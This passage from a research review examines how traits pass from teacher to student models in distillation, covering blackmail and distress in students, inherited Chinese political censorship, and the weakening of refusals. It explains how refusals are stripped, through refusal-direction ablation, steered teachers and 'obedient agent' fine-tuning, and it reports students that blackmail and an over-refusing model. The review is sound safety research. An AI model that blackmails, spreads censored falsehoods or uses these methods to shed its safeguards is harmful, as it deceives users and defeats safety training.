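Subliminal learning in the strict sense probably does not explain these results, because Cloud and colleagues found that it requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and these teachers and students did not. Tang and colleagues found exceptions when training on text, but most were tiny. Similar origins did not help in phantom transfer either. Gemma 3's answers made Qwen3-14B name Reagan 96% of the time, but Gemma 4 12B only 6%. A commenter on *Subliminal learning across models* proposed keeping the term "subliminal learning" for effects that do not cross between models and calling the others "subtle generalization".

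Steering vectors also explain less here than they do between copies of one model, where they account for much of the transfer. Draganov and colleagues steered a teacher towards the target and trained students on its unfiltered answers. Although these answers expressed the preference openly, the students usually acquired less of it than they did from the filtered data. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait did not help it predict text in which Qwen openly expressed the same trait.

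Associations from pretraining explain the self-identification results well. Models have read a lot of text by GPT and Claude next to their names, so a student that learns the style recalls the name. Draganov and colleagues suggest that phantom transfer works similarly, because different models have learned from the same human writing to associate certain words and ways of framing a subject with Britain or Catholicism. If so, open-ended prompts matter because they give the teacher more chances to use those words and framings.

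The evidence for distress and blackmail is less direct. The student might infer a general character from Gemma's ordinary answers, perhaps from an eager or emotional tone, and that character might include fragility under criticism. Google DeepMind's results count against a simple version of this idea, in which students infer a single Gemini character. If they did, its traits should have transferred together, but changing the teacher affected distress and blackmail differently.

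The remaining explanation is that the filters missed related content, such as mild distress or a readiness to play roles. This fits blackmail best, because the experimenters found a related behaviour and could reduce blackmail by changing it. It fits distress less well, because the stricter filter should have helped more if mild but recognisable examples were responsible.

These last two explanations overlap. A phrase like "bin liners" is unnoticed British content, and it affects the student because pretraining linked it to Britain. Whether anyone could recognise the connection matters for auditing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* points out that if a signal has meaning, a better audit of the data might find it even if the auditor doesn't know the source, but that this wouldn't work for a signal that depends on accidental features of one network.

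### Predicting a trait from the data

Persona vectors are one attempt at such an audit. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, and comes from the same kind of comparison between activations with and without the trait. To assess a dataset, one then computes

ΔP = (1/N) Σᵢ v · [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, yᵢ⁰)]

where v is the persona vector scaled to length 1, yᵢ is the teacher's answer to prompt i, yᵢ⁰ is the answer the student would have given before training, and h is the student's average activation over an answer. A positive value means that the teacher's answers show more of the trait than the student's own. Chen and colleagues found that this difference predicted well how far training would shift traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts.

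Persona vectors can predict a shift before training, but only for traits that someone has thought to measure. If Gemma's student blackmails because it has become readier to play roles, for example, a vector for malice might show nothing in answers that contain only harmless role-play. Jürß and Liò avoid this problem by searching an open vocabulary, but their method identifies subjects and not attitudes, so a dataset of arguments against Catholicism could look much like one of arguments for it. They also describe a method that comes closer to testing the student itself, in which Mengru Wang and colleagues add a dataset's average activation to an untrained model and observe how its behaviour changes.

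A distiller can also train a small student and test it, which cost Conmy little more than $30. This would have revealed Gemma's distress but not the blackmail, which appeared in Nemotron but in neither the 9-billion-parameter Qwen student nor a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

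## Political censorship under three sets of prompts

Many Chinese language models either refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or repeat the Chinese government's account of them. Experimenters have tested whether a student picks up this censorship when it is distilled on finance problems, general assistant prompts, or questions about China.

The censorship is a trained behavior, since the models have often learned the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3 models frequently make false statements on these subjects but occasionally answer correctly. A student could learn the refusals, the false statements or both.

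Some censorship doesn't pass to the student because it happens outside the teacher model. According to *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how readily models help with political influence operations, the company behind Kimi K3 uses an external filter to block 55 of 200 prompts critical of China. A distiller who sends one of these prompts gets an error message instead of a model response for the student to imitate.

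### Finance problems

CTGT, a San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models, published the finance experiment in July 2026. Its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, announced it on Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the main student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

The test has 152 matched pairs of questions, one about China and one about a similar subject elsewhere. For example, a question about the Great Leap Forward has a partner about the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. A model that is reluctant to discuss any atrocity should do equally badly on both. Four judge models from different companies scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely (0.948) with 96 scores given by people. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a company blog's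 analysis of the experiment, explains how CTGT turned these scores into a measure of censorship:

avoidance = 100 − average score

gap = avoidance on questions about China − avoidance on their partners

| Model | Avoidance, China | Avoidance, partners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 71.2 | 25.8 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B taught by itself | 15.5 | 15.2 | 0.3 |
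| GPT-OSS-120B taught by DeepSeek | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The teacher's gap is about seven standard deviations from chance. *InfoOps Bench* independently found the same tendency in DeepSeek V4 Flash. The model complied with 96% of the benchmark's prompts about benign claims but only 18% of those about claims critical of China, the largest drop among nineteen models.

The self-taught student is the control here, with GPT-OSS as its own control teacher. The transfer fraction is (−1.4 − 0.3) / (45.5 − 0.4), or about −0.04. cgorlla reports that every student ended within one point of its base, but in Penligent's figures the gap of DeepSeek's student moved 1.8 points away from the teacher's.

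However, DeepSeek had little opportunity to influence the student. When GPT-OSS got a finance problem wrong, CTGT found the first mistake in its reasoning and inserted a short hint there, written by DeepSeek. GPT-OSS then continued from the hint in its own words, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 tokens. The training data comprised 220 prompts, 176 on-policy examples and 181 completions for ordinary fine-tuning. It covered topics such as option pricing and included no subjects sensitive in China. At 100 tokens each, the 176 on-policy examples contain fewer than 18,000 tokens.

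The control also calls into question how much the student learned from DeepSeek. Penligent notes that GPT-OSS improved almost as much with its own hints as with DeepSeek's, and CTGT chose the self-taught version for release. If most of the improvement didn't depend on DeepSeek, the hints may have carried very little from the teacher, and the experiment is weak evidence that a student can learn a teacher's skills without its censorship.

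The test could also have missed a transfer of two or three points. If 45 points are seven standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 6.5 points. The students' gaps are probably less noisy than the teacher's, because their answers to the two questions in a pair differ less, but the noise could still hide an effect that small.

Several commenters on Hacker News objected that nobody should expect finance problems to transmit censorship. cgorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result too, but wanted data from a realistic task to inform the policy debate. CTGT has a commercial interest in that debate because it sells distilled models. Gorlla told Semafor that financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese releases, partly because they fear inherited censorship. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese models. It has published its prompts, scoring rules and code, so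 others can check the result.

Semafor presented the findings as undercutting a major US government concern about Chinese models, but noted that they cover only one pair of models and don't identify a mechanism. GPT-OSS had hardly any censorship to begin with and CTGT removed none, so the findings don't support the reporter's conclusion that censorship seems easy to remove. When the student said that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", which DeepSeek had denied, it was probably giving much the same answer as before training.

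The finding doesn't apply to companies that build directly on a Chinese model's weights, as the coding company Cursor did with Kimi 2.5, because their products start with whatever censorship those weights contain.

### General prompts

Conmy tested censorship with the same 20,000 general prompts used in the distress and blackmail experiments, and got a very different result. The teacher was the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, a base model from Meta, because Conmy found that Qwen's base model already showed a good deal of censorship.

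Casademunt and colleagues created the test. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, then asked Qwen3-32B each one five times. Of the 100 questions it answered least accurately, they reserved 90 for testing. They then extracted more than 1,500 facts from answers by GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, keeping only those that appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers and that a second model confirmed. For a question about how people in China commemorate the Tiananmen protests, the facts include candles and the Goddess of Democracy. A judge model decides whether an answer mentions each fact, omits it or contradicts it.

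Conmy's main measure was the share of facts that a model contradicts. It counts false statements but not refusals, so a model that refused every question would score 0%. Because the questions are those on which a Qwen model did worst, the score is also a poor guide to how often Qwen misleads people in ordinary use.

Qwen, the teacher, contradicted about 44% of the facts. Llama, the student, contradicted about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, closing about 79% of the gap, (35 − 1) / (44 − 1). This happened even though Conmy had removed the only 4 training examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China.

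This comparison is with an untrained base model, so it doesn't give a transfer fraction. Base models often fail to answer properly, and an answer that states no facts can't contradict the facts. Training on any assistant's answers would teach a small model to make confident statements, some of them wrong, so part of the 34-point rise may be ordinary error. Matched questions about other countries, like CTGT's, would help separate error from censorship, as would counting how many of the false statements agree with the Chinese government's position.

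If much of the rise is censorship, the student must have learned it from something in Qwen's ordinary answers. Conmy mentions follow-up work by Helena Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente suggesting that more general political content may be responsible. For example, Qwen might defend state authority when it writes about protests in other countries. A classifier that detects content about China would let such answers through, and the student could extend the attitude to China. This would be generalisation from related behaviour, and someone who knew what to look for could find that behaviour in the data.

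Removing the political answers might not solve the problem, though. Rosser and Lee tried to prevent several behaviours in Olmo, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides, by filtering its broad training data. For most of them, removing the examples that seemed responsible had little effect.

The student might also have recognised Qwen's style and adopted the positions it associated with a Chinese assistant. Conmy ruled out a similar explanation for distress, but that doesn't rule it out for censorship. Llama-3.2-3B is an older model, and the self-identification study found weaker associations between style and maker in older base models.

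Unrelated training can also change how a model answers questions about China. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned censored Qwen models on examples of honesty about other subjects, and this was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers on censored subjects. This suggests that censorship in those models is connected to more general behaviour, at least when the training pushes towards honesty. It is therefore more plausible that unrelated training could also make answers about China less truthful, but Qwen's everyday answers are not obviously dishonest, so training on them is not the exact reverse of training on honesty.

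### Questions about China

In another experiment, Conmy added 660 questions about China to the 20,000 general prompts. When Qwen answered the China questions, the student contradicted 48% of the facts in the test, roughly the same rate as Qwen. When Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on this subject, answered them instead, the student contradicted about 5%. Qwen still answered all the general prompts, which made up about 97% of the data.

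Openly censored answers therefore strengthened the effect much less than honest answers weakened it. The blackmail experiment showed the same asymmetry. The 660 honest answers may also have taught the student some of the facts covered by the test, so the drop to 5% may reflect new knowledge as well as a change in its willingness to tell the truth.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that far fewer examples can be enough if the rest of the data is narrow. They collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 censors but that three Western models do not treat as harmful. R1 normally reasons at length before answering, but on 97% of these prompts it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. It refused the rest outright.

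Naseh and colleagues then added up to 30 of the Taiwan prompts, with censored answers, to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture for five epochs and tested it on 200 other prompts about Taiwan.

| Taiwan examples added | Form of the answers | Censored answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | Stock statements | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen for variety | Stock statements | 84.5% |
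| 10 | The same refusal each time | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | Stock statements | 95.5% |

Ten examples make up about 1% of the data. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the fixed refusal worked best because the student could easily memorise it. The stock statements probably benefit from the same effect, since they also closely resemble one another. When many training answers are nearly identical, their effects on the weights add up instead of partly cancelling out.

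Skill tests would not have revealed the change. Without Taiwan examples, the student scored 84.6% on competition mathematics problems and 41.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. With 30 Taiwan examples, it scored 81.2% and 43.4%.

However, the more examples the experimenters added, the more often the student censored answers on ten sensitive topics other than Taiwan. It also began answering some ordinary science questions without reasoning first, which suggests that it had copied the form of R1's censored answers as well as their content.

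Such small numbers of examples may not be enough for every student. The Qwen2.5 models come from Alibaba, a Chinese company, and already have some censorship of their own. Ten examples might have strengthened an existing tendency, and a model without one might need more. Training a Llama student on the same Taiwan examples would test this.

### DeepSeek's own distilled models

Long before these experiments, DeepSeek had distilled R1 into six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, using about 800,000 samples. The students became strong at mathematics and coding. Naseh and colleagues tested each student on all 10,030 prompts and found censored answers to about 15 to 30 of them (0.15% to 0.30%).

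Most of the remaining cases concerned the Tiananmen massacre. The students usually wrote some reasoning, not always coherent, before refusing. Naseh and colleagues think the training data may have contained a few censored examples. DeepSeek's data most likely contained very few. If such examples had made up 1% of the data, as in the ten-example experiment, they would have numbered 8,000, and the students would probably have censored far more.

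*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless states that R1's censorship transfers to models distilled from it. The counts in *R1dacted* do not support this for refusals and stock statements, though they might miss subtler censorship, such as a detailed answer that omits an important fact. But Casademunt and colleagues left the 70-billion-weight Llama student out of their own test because it made false statements much less often than R1. They suggest that the lower rate may be due to distillation into an uncensored Llama model.

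Some traces of censorship may remain inside the students. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) examined the internal activations of reasoning models distilled from R1 and found an additional dimension of censorship, which they call "thought suppression". They studied how the censorship works and how to control it, so their findings are compatible with censored answers being rare.

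Conmy's result is hard to attribute to the amount of data alone, because DeepSeek's students trained on 40 times as many samples as Conmy's student and showed almost no open censorship. However, Conmy counted false statements, while Naseh and colleagues counted refusals and stock statements, so the two results are not directly comparable. A simple fix would be to run Conmy's test on all six DeepSeek students.

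### A Qwen model that called itself Claude

The self-identification study tested political positions in the other direction, with uncensored teachers and a Chinese student, the large post-trained model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. After one epoch on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, the student identified as Claude in 40.3% of answers about its identity, compared with 4.0% for a student trained on human-written answers.

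The researchers then asked it 20 questions on subjects sensitive in China, five times each. A judge model classified each answer as asserting the Chinese government's position, refusing, presenting both sides or criticising the government. Claude and GPT-4o almost never asserted the government's position, but every Qwen student asserted it much more often. Claude's student called Taiwan an inalienable part of China in all five of its answers on the subject, whereas Claude had called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

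This counts against the idea that a student that recognises its teacher's style takes on the teacher's whole character. But the student still didn't identify as Claude in most conversations, and the researchers didn't report its political answers separately for the conversations in which it did.

Changing the speaker does sometimes change a Qwen model's answers. Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a transcript in which a censored Chinese AI had answered a question and an "Unbiased AI" was to reply next. Qwen often replied truthfully in that role. The transcript indicates how the reply should differ, whereas the name Claude alone may not suggest anything about Taiwan.

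### Why finance and general prompts gave different results

cgorlla points to the different starting weights of DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, since subliminal learning normally requires a shared initialisation. This may explain why the finance data carried no hidden signal, but it can't explain the difference from Conmy's result, because Qwen and Llama also started from different weights. Tang and Yen likewise found that harm avoidance passed between model families through correct science solutions. The experiments differ in several other ways that could matter.

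| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 220 on finance | 20,000 on general subjects |
| Teacher's contribution | Short hints | Complete answers |
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B, post-trained | Llama-3.2-3B, base model |
| Measure | Gap between matched questions | Share of facts contradicted |

Under the learning-dynamics formula, if the training steps are small, the total change in a student's answer to a question about China is roughly the sum of the steps' effects. Breadth matters because training on a general prompt about a protest or an election probably changes more of the weights that affect that answer than training on an option-pricing problem does. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, broad prompts transferred misalignment more strongly than mathematics prompts did, but no one has yet made this comparison for censorship with everything else kept the same.

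The amount of data determines how many such effects add up. Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts in the distress experiment came to about 18 million tokens. If Qwen's were similar in length, Conmy's student trained on about a thousand times as many tokens as CTGT's on-policy examples contain. The teacher wrote almost all of the tokens Conmy's student trained on, while CTGT's student wrote its own continuations.

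The learning rate multiplies the effect of every training step. Conmy used a rate of 0.0006 in the distress and blackmail experiments and describes it as high. In a small student, a high rate could cause large changes in behaviour that a lower rate would avoid. But the self-identification study used 0.00047, the recommended default for its training software, and its Qwen student kept its political positions. So a high learning rate alone doesn't guarantee that political positions will transfer.

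Post-training could matter too. GPT-OSS already answered questions about China in a settled and mostly accurate way, so a small shift from training would rarely change its answers, whereas Conmy's base model had no settled way of answering. The Qwen student that called itself Claude also fits this explanation. But post-training offers only limited protection, since Nemotron learned blackmail from general prompts and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to censor Taiwan from ten direct examples.

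The two results are therefore compatible, but they don't show which difference is responsible. Conmy's experiment is the better starting point because it produced an effect that further changes could remove. In the most useful comparison, Qwen would write complete answers to two prompt sets, one general and one on finance, with the same number of prompts and about the same number of tokens. The students would be the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, trained at the same learning rate.

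Each of these four students would need a control that learned from an honest teacher's answers to the same prompts. With three seeds each, that makes 24 training runs. At the roughly $30 per run that Conmy paid to train a larger student, training would cost about $720, plus the cost of generating and judging answers. The test should include matched questions about other countries. It should also count the facts that students state correctly as well as those they contradict, since a base model trained only on finance may give few usable answers about politics.

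If Qwen's general students made more false statements about China than their controls but its finance students did not, the breadth of the prompts would be the likely cause. If the finance prompts affected only the base model, GPT-OSS's earlier post-training would probably explain much of CTGT's result. If they affected both the base and post-trained models, the small amount of data or the use of hints would be a more likely explanation. Repeating the run with the strongest effect using only 220 prompts, and then at a lower learning rate, would separate those remaining causes.

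## Refusal of harmful requests, with and without harmful prompts

Most post-trained models already refuse to help with crimes or weapons before distillation, so distillation can remove the student's refusals as well as copy the teacher's. Some students became more willing to help with harm after training on prompts that included no harmful requests, and so did some students trained only on harmful requests.

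### Early imitation models

After ChatGPT appeared, many developers trained open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using base models with up to 13 billion weights. Most of their data came from about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. The more of this data a student trained on, the less toxic its text became on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that students inherit the teacher's safety habits and learn to abstain as ChatGPT does.

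The toxicity score supports a weaker conclusion because it measures offensive wording, and a student can politely explain how to pick a lock. The experiment also had no control teacher, so any courteous assistant's answers might have lowered the score as much. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, training on the broad conversations lowered the 7-billion-weight student's score from 17 to 10, whereas training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same type raised it to 22.

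Real users make some harmful requests, so their ShareGPT conversations contain refusals that nobody added on purpose. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, note that Vicuna, a model trained on ShareGPT, refuses to explain how to kill someone. To see what happens when the data has few such examples, they trained base LLaMA models on 20,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, whose answers came from a closed commercial model. Of the 7-billion-weight student's first 50 answers to malicious instructions, 44 were unsafe.

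Bianchi and colleagues next added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers by GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. Adding only 100 made harmful answers less common, and 500 (2.4% of the data) to 1,000 were enough for a large improvement. Scores on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. A small number of safety examples thus taught a base model to answer harmful requests more safely, which thousands of ordinary answers had not done.

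### Harmless prompts and an ordinary teacher

A post-trained student already refuses some harmful requests, and it can lose those refusals during distillation. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into three smaller, post-trained models from the same families, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. The only prompts were 11,435 harmless instructions from Dolly, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss came from Dolly's human-written reference answers, and half from the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's token probabilities. Training used LoRA for eight epochs.

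The comparison is between two formats for the same text. The chat format surrounds the text with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The plain format omits the markers and puts the text under ordinary headings. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with every model tested in the chat format.

| Student | Test | Before training | After plain-format training | After chat-format training |
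|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

Chat-format training weakened refusals in all three students, but by very different amounts. On two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no distilled student complied more than 11% of the time. A distiller who checked only those sets would have missed most of Gemma's change.

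Plain-format students kept more of their refusals but learned less of the task. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22 to 24 with the plain format and to 30 with the chat format.

### Whose format matters

Budathoki and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the student's format. They tested this by giving the teacher and student the same instructions in different formats, with these attack success rates:

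| Student's format | Teacher's format | LLaMA, SORRY-Bench | LLaMA, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 27.4 | 29.8 | 19.2 | 14.3 |
| Plain | Chat | 26.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 12.5 |
| Chat | Plain | 28.3 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 12.8 |
| Chat | Chat | 30.9 | 39.8 | 51.4 | 19.6 |

These figures do not show that the student's format matters more than the teacher's. When the teacher used the chat format, switching Gemma from plain to chat raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 16.9% to 51.4%. When Gemma used the chat format, making the same switch for the teacher raised the rate almost as much, from 18.3% to 51.4%. When the teacher used the plain format, switching the student to chat lowered three of the four rates.

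The argument for the student's format relies on the two mismatched rows, where the chat-format students' rates are higher by 0.3 to 2 points. Such small differences could easily come from chance. The large losses mostly require both teacher and student to use the chat format, as Budathoki and colleagues observe elsewhere in the paper. A mismatch might protect refusals because the student learns less from a teacher that receives a different input. Task scores for the mismatched students would help test this, but the comparison covers only safety.

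LLaMA's HarmBench rate of 29.8% with both sides in plain format is the exception, and it appears to be fragile. When Budathoki and colleagues reversed the direction of the KL divergence, the rate was 12.6%, almost the same as before training, while chat-format training still brought LLaMA to 26.6%. The original student's rate also fell to 17.5% when they removed the markers for the start of the text and the end of a turn from the test prompts, compared with 16.4% for the untrained model.

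Testing in the chat format also makes plain-format training look safer than it is. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the models in the plain format, the plain-trained LLaMA complied with 51% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 35% before training. Gemma's rate rose from 20% to 41% and Qwen's from 45% to 58%. Plain-format training had weakened refusals, but mostly where the input resembled the training data, as the learning-dynamics formula would suggest. A company that accepts only chat-format input might benefit from this difference, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose the format.

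### Drift without a harmful teacher

The LLaMA student drifted away from its teacher's refusal behavior, complying with more harmful requests after training than before. Copying the teacher's refusals should have made it safer, because the original 8-billion-parameter teacher complied with only 13.3% of SORRY-Bench requests and 8.7% of HarmBench requests, less than the student did before training.

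An appendix labels the teachers used for distillation as fine-tuned, which complicates the comparison with their students. Ordinary fine-tuning in the chat format had reportedly raised the LLaMA teacher's rates to 16.4% and 15.7%, still well below its student's. The same kind of fine-tuning had reportedly raised the Gemma teacher's SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1% to 46.4%. If Gemma's student learned from that version, some of the student's rise to 51.4% could have been transferred from the teacher.

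Training without a teacher would separate the two, but Budathoki and colleagues' results for it are unreliable. Some entries in a table of percentages seem to be fractions, and Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate after plain-format fine-tuning is 28.7% in one table and 17.8% in another.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained post-trained models for one epoch on Dolly's human-written answers, with no teacher involved. They then measured the share of 330 harmful requests for which a judge gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness rating. That share rose from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Alpaca raised it slightly more, to 16.1% and 31.8% respectively. In further runs on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful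 answers.

Harmless text can weaken refusals much more if it teaches obedience. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model adopted the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" or carried out innocent instructions after a fixed phrase of agreement. None contained harmful material or was flagged by OpenAI's moderation system. After ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87% of requests, up from 0%. Llama-2 reached 72% after five epochs. The test requests used the same identity and phrasing as the training data, so the result doesn't show what would happen in ordinary use. But it does make it more plausible that a student loses refusals partly by learning to begin every answer cooperatively, a habit it might also learn from a thousand worked mathematics problems.

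### A direction for refusal

The next distillation experiment required a teacher that had lost its refusals but kept its other abilities. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, provided the method. At each layer, a model represents each token as a vector of activations, typically several thousand numbers long. They recorded these vectors at the end of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

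r = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless instructions

This gives one candidate vector for every layer and token position considered. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. To remove its direction from an activation x, they computed

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The dot product measures how far x extends along the refusal direction, and the subtraction sets that component to zero while leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged.

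In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests they had refused. Adding it to the activations made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction during use, so anyone with an open-weight model can remove most of its refusals without training it.

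A single direction is useful for controlling refusal but does not fully explain it. Arditi and colleagues found that, after the edit, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt but only 23% with its default one, which contains safety instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identified distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. According to a review of later research in *Minionese* (2026), models also represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. A model may therefore comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

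Budathoki and colleagues recomputed the direction in each distilled student and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. After chat-format training the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for LLaMA. After plain-format training it was at least 0.97 for all three. They took these measurements in the chat format too, so the high values for the plain-format students may partly reflect the mismatch between training and testing formats.

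The chat-trained students kept part of the refusal mechanism. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the remaining refusal direction, compliance with 40 harmful requests rose from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. LLaMA's compliance fell, but only because many of its answers became repetitive or irrelevant.

### Harmless prompts and a weakened teacher

Konig and colleagues used the same kind of vector to weaken refusals by degrees. While the teacher was writing, they changed its activations at eight layers according to

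h′ = h + αv

where v is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and a negative α suppresses refusal. At α = −0.25, for instance, they subtracted a quarter of the difference. They discarded repetitive or failed answers and kept only prompts on which the unmodified and the steered teacher had both produced usable text. Each student was a fresh copy of the unmodified model.

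Their transfer ratio, τ, is the transfer fraction calculated from attack success rates, which the table gives in percent. The α = 0 column shows the controls, which are the unmodified teacher and its student. The table omits the mildest setting, where the teachers' rates had barely changed.

| | α = 0 | α = −0.10 | α = −0.15 | α = −0.20 | α = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
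| Llama-2 student | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Qwen's students became steadily more compliant as their teacher did. Llama-2's students' compliance hardly changed while their teacher's rose to 45%, then jumped when the teacher's reached 94%. Konig and colleagues call this a sharp threshold and suggest that Llama-2's stronger safety training causes it.

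The evidence for weaker transfer at mild settings is stronger than the evidence for a threshold. No teacher was measured between 45% and 94% compliance, so a smoothly steepening curve would fit as well as a sudden step. If students had gained a quarter of their teacher's increase at every setting, the student of the 45% teacher would have complied with about 13% of requests. It complied with 5 out of 100 (95% confidence interval about 2% to 11%). The shortfall is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain because there was only one student per setting.

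Konig and colleagues argue that Llama-2's mild settings must have carried enough signal, because Qwen's students responded at the same values of α. But α multiplies a different vector in each model, and the same value weakened Qwen's refusals more. A fairer comparison uses settings at which the teachers complied about equally often. When the Llama-2 teacher's compliance rate was 45% and the Qwen teacher's was 59%, their students' rates were 3 and 19 points above their controls, respectively, so a substantial difference remains.

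Refusals could also change at a threshold even if the student learns gradually, because an answer changes only when training pushes the student across a boundary, as with the close decisions in ManagerBench. On harmful requests, Llama-2 may start farther from that boundary than Qwen. Measuring the students' activations along the refusal direction would test this explanation. If it is correct, a distilled Llama-2 that still refuses could be much easier to push into compliance by further training.

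It is also uncertain how the transfer from teacher to student happens. Konig and colleagues describe it as subliminal, and the setting favours subliminal learning because teacher and student share their initial weights. This explanation also fits the finding by Blank and colleagues that students of a steered teacher learn a steering vector similar to the teacher's. But a teacher with suppressed refusals may also answer harmless prompts more eagerly or with fewer warnings, and a student could generalise from that visible style.

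Another missing comparison is a teacher steered equally strongly in a random direction. Without it, we can't rule out that some of the effect comes from disturbing the teacher's writing in general. This is a particular concern for Llama-2, because that teacher's test answers contained nonsense at the strongest setting. Qwen produced none at any setting, so its results are more convincing.

None of these results show what would happen if the teacher were weakened and the student came from another model family. Tang and Yen used teachers and students from different families, but their teachers refused about equally often. Refusals that depend on a secret trigger seem to transfer less easily, even between related models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that little of this behaviour survives training on sampled text.

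After training on 1,000 harmless prompts answered by their own unmodified model, the control students drifted little, complying with only one or two more harmful requests in 100 than that model did. Budathoki and colleagues' students often drifted much further. They trained on more examples for more epochs, and half of their loss came from answers in other people's words, which change a student more than its own model's wording does. This suggests that training weakens refusals less when the text resembles what the student would have written, although the student usually learns less from such text.

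### Only harmful prompts

The obvious way to copy a teacher's refusals is to train the student on the teacher's answers to many harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, using 28,190 prompts in ten languages from the XSafety dataset. The teacher was OpenAI's o1-mini, which complied with only 3.1% of the requests in their test. They used LoRA to fine-tune post-trained models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on the teacher's answers for two epochs.

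The test, MultiJail, has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. Only four of those languages were in the training data. GPT-4o judged each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. Its last column comes from a second experiment in which the students trained only on simple refusals.

| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals |
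|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
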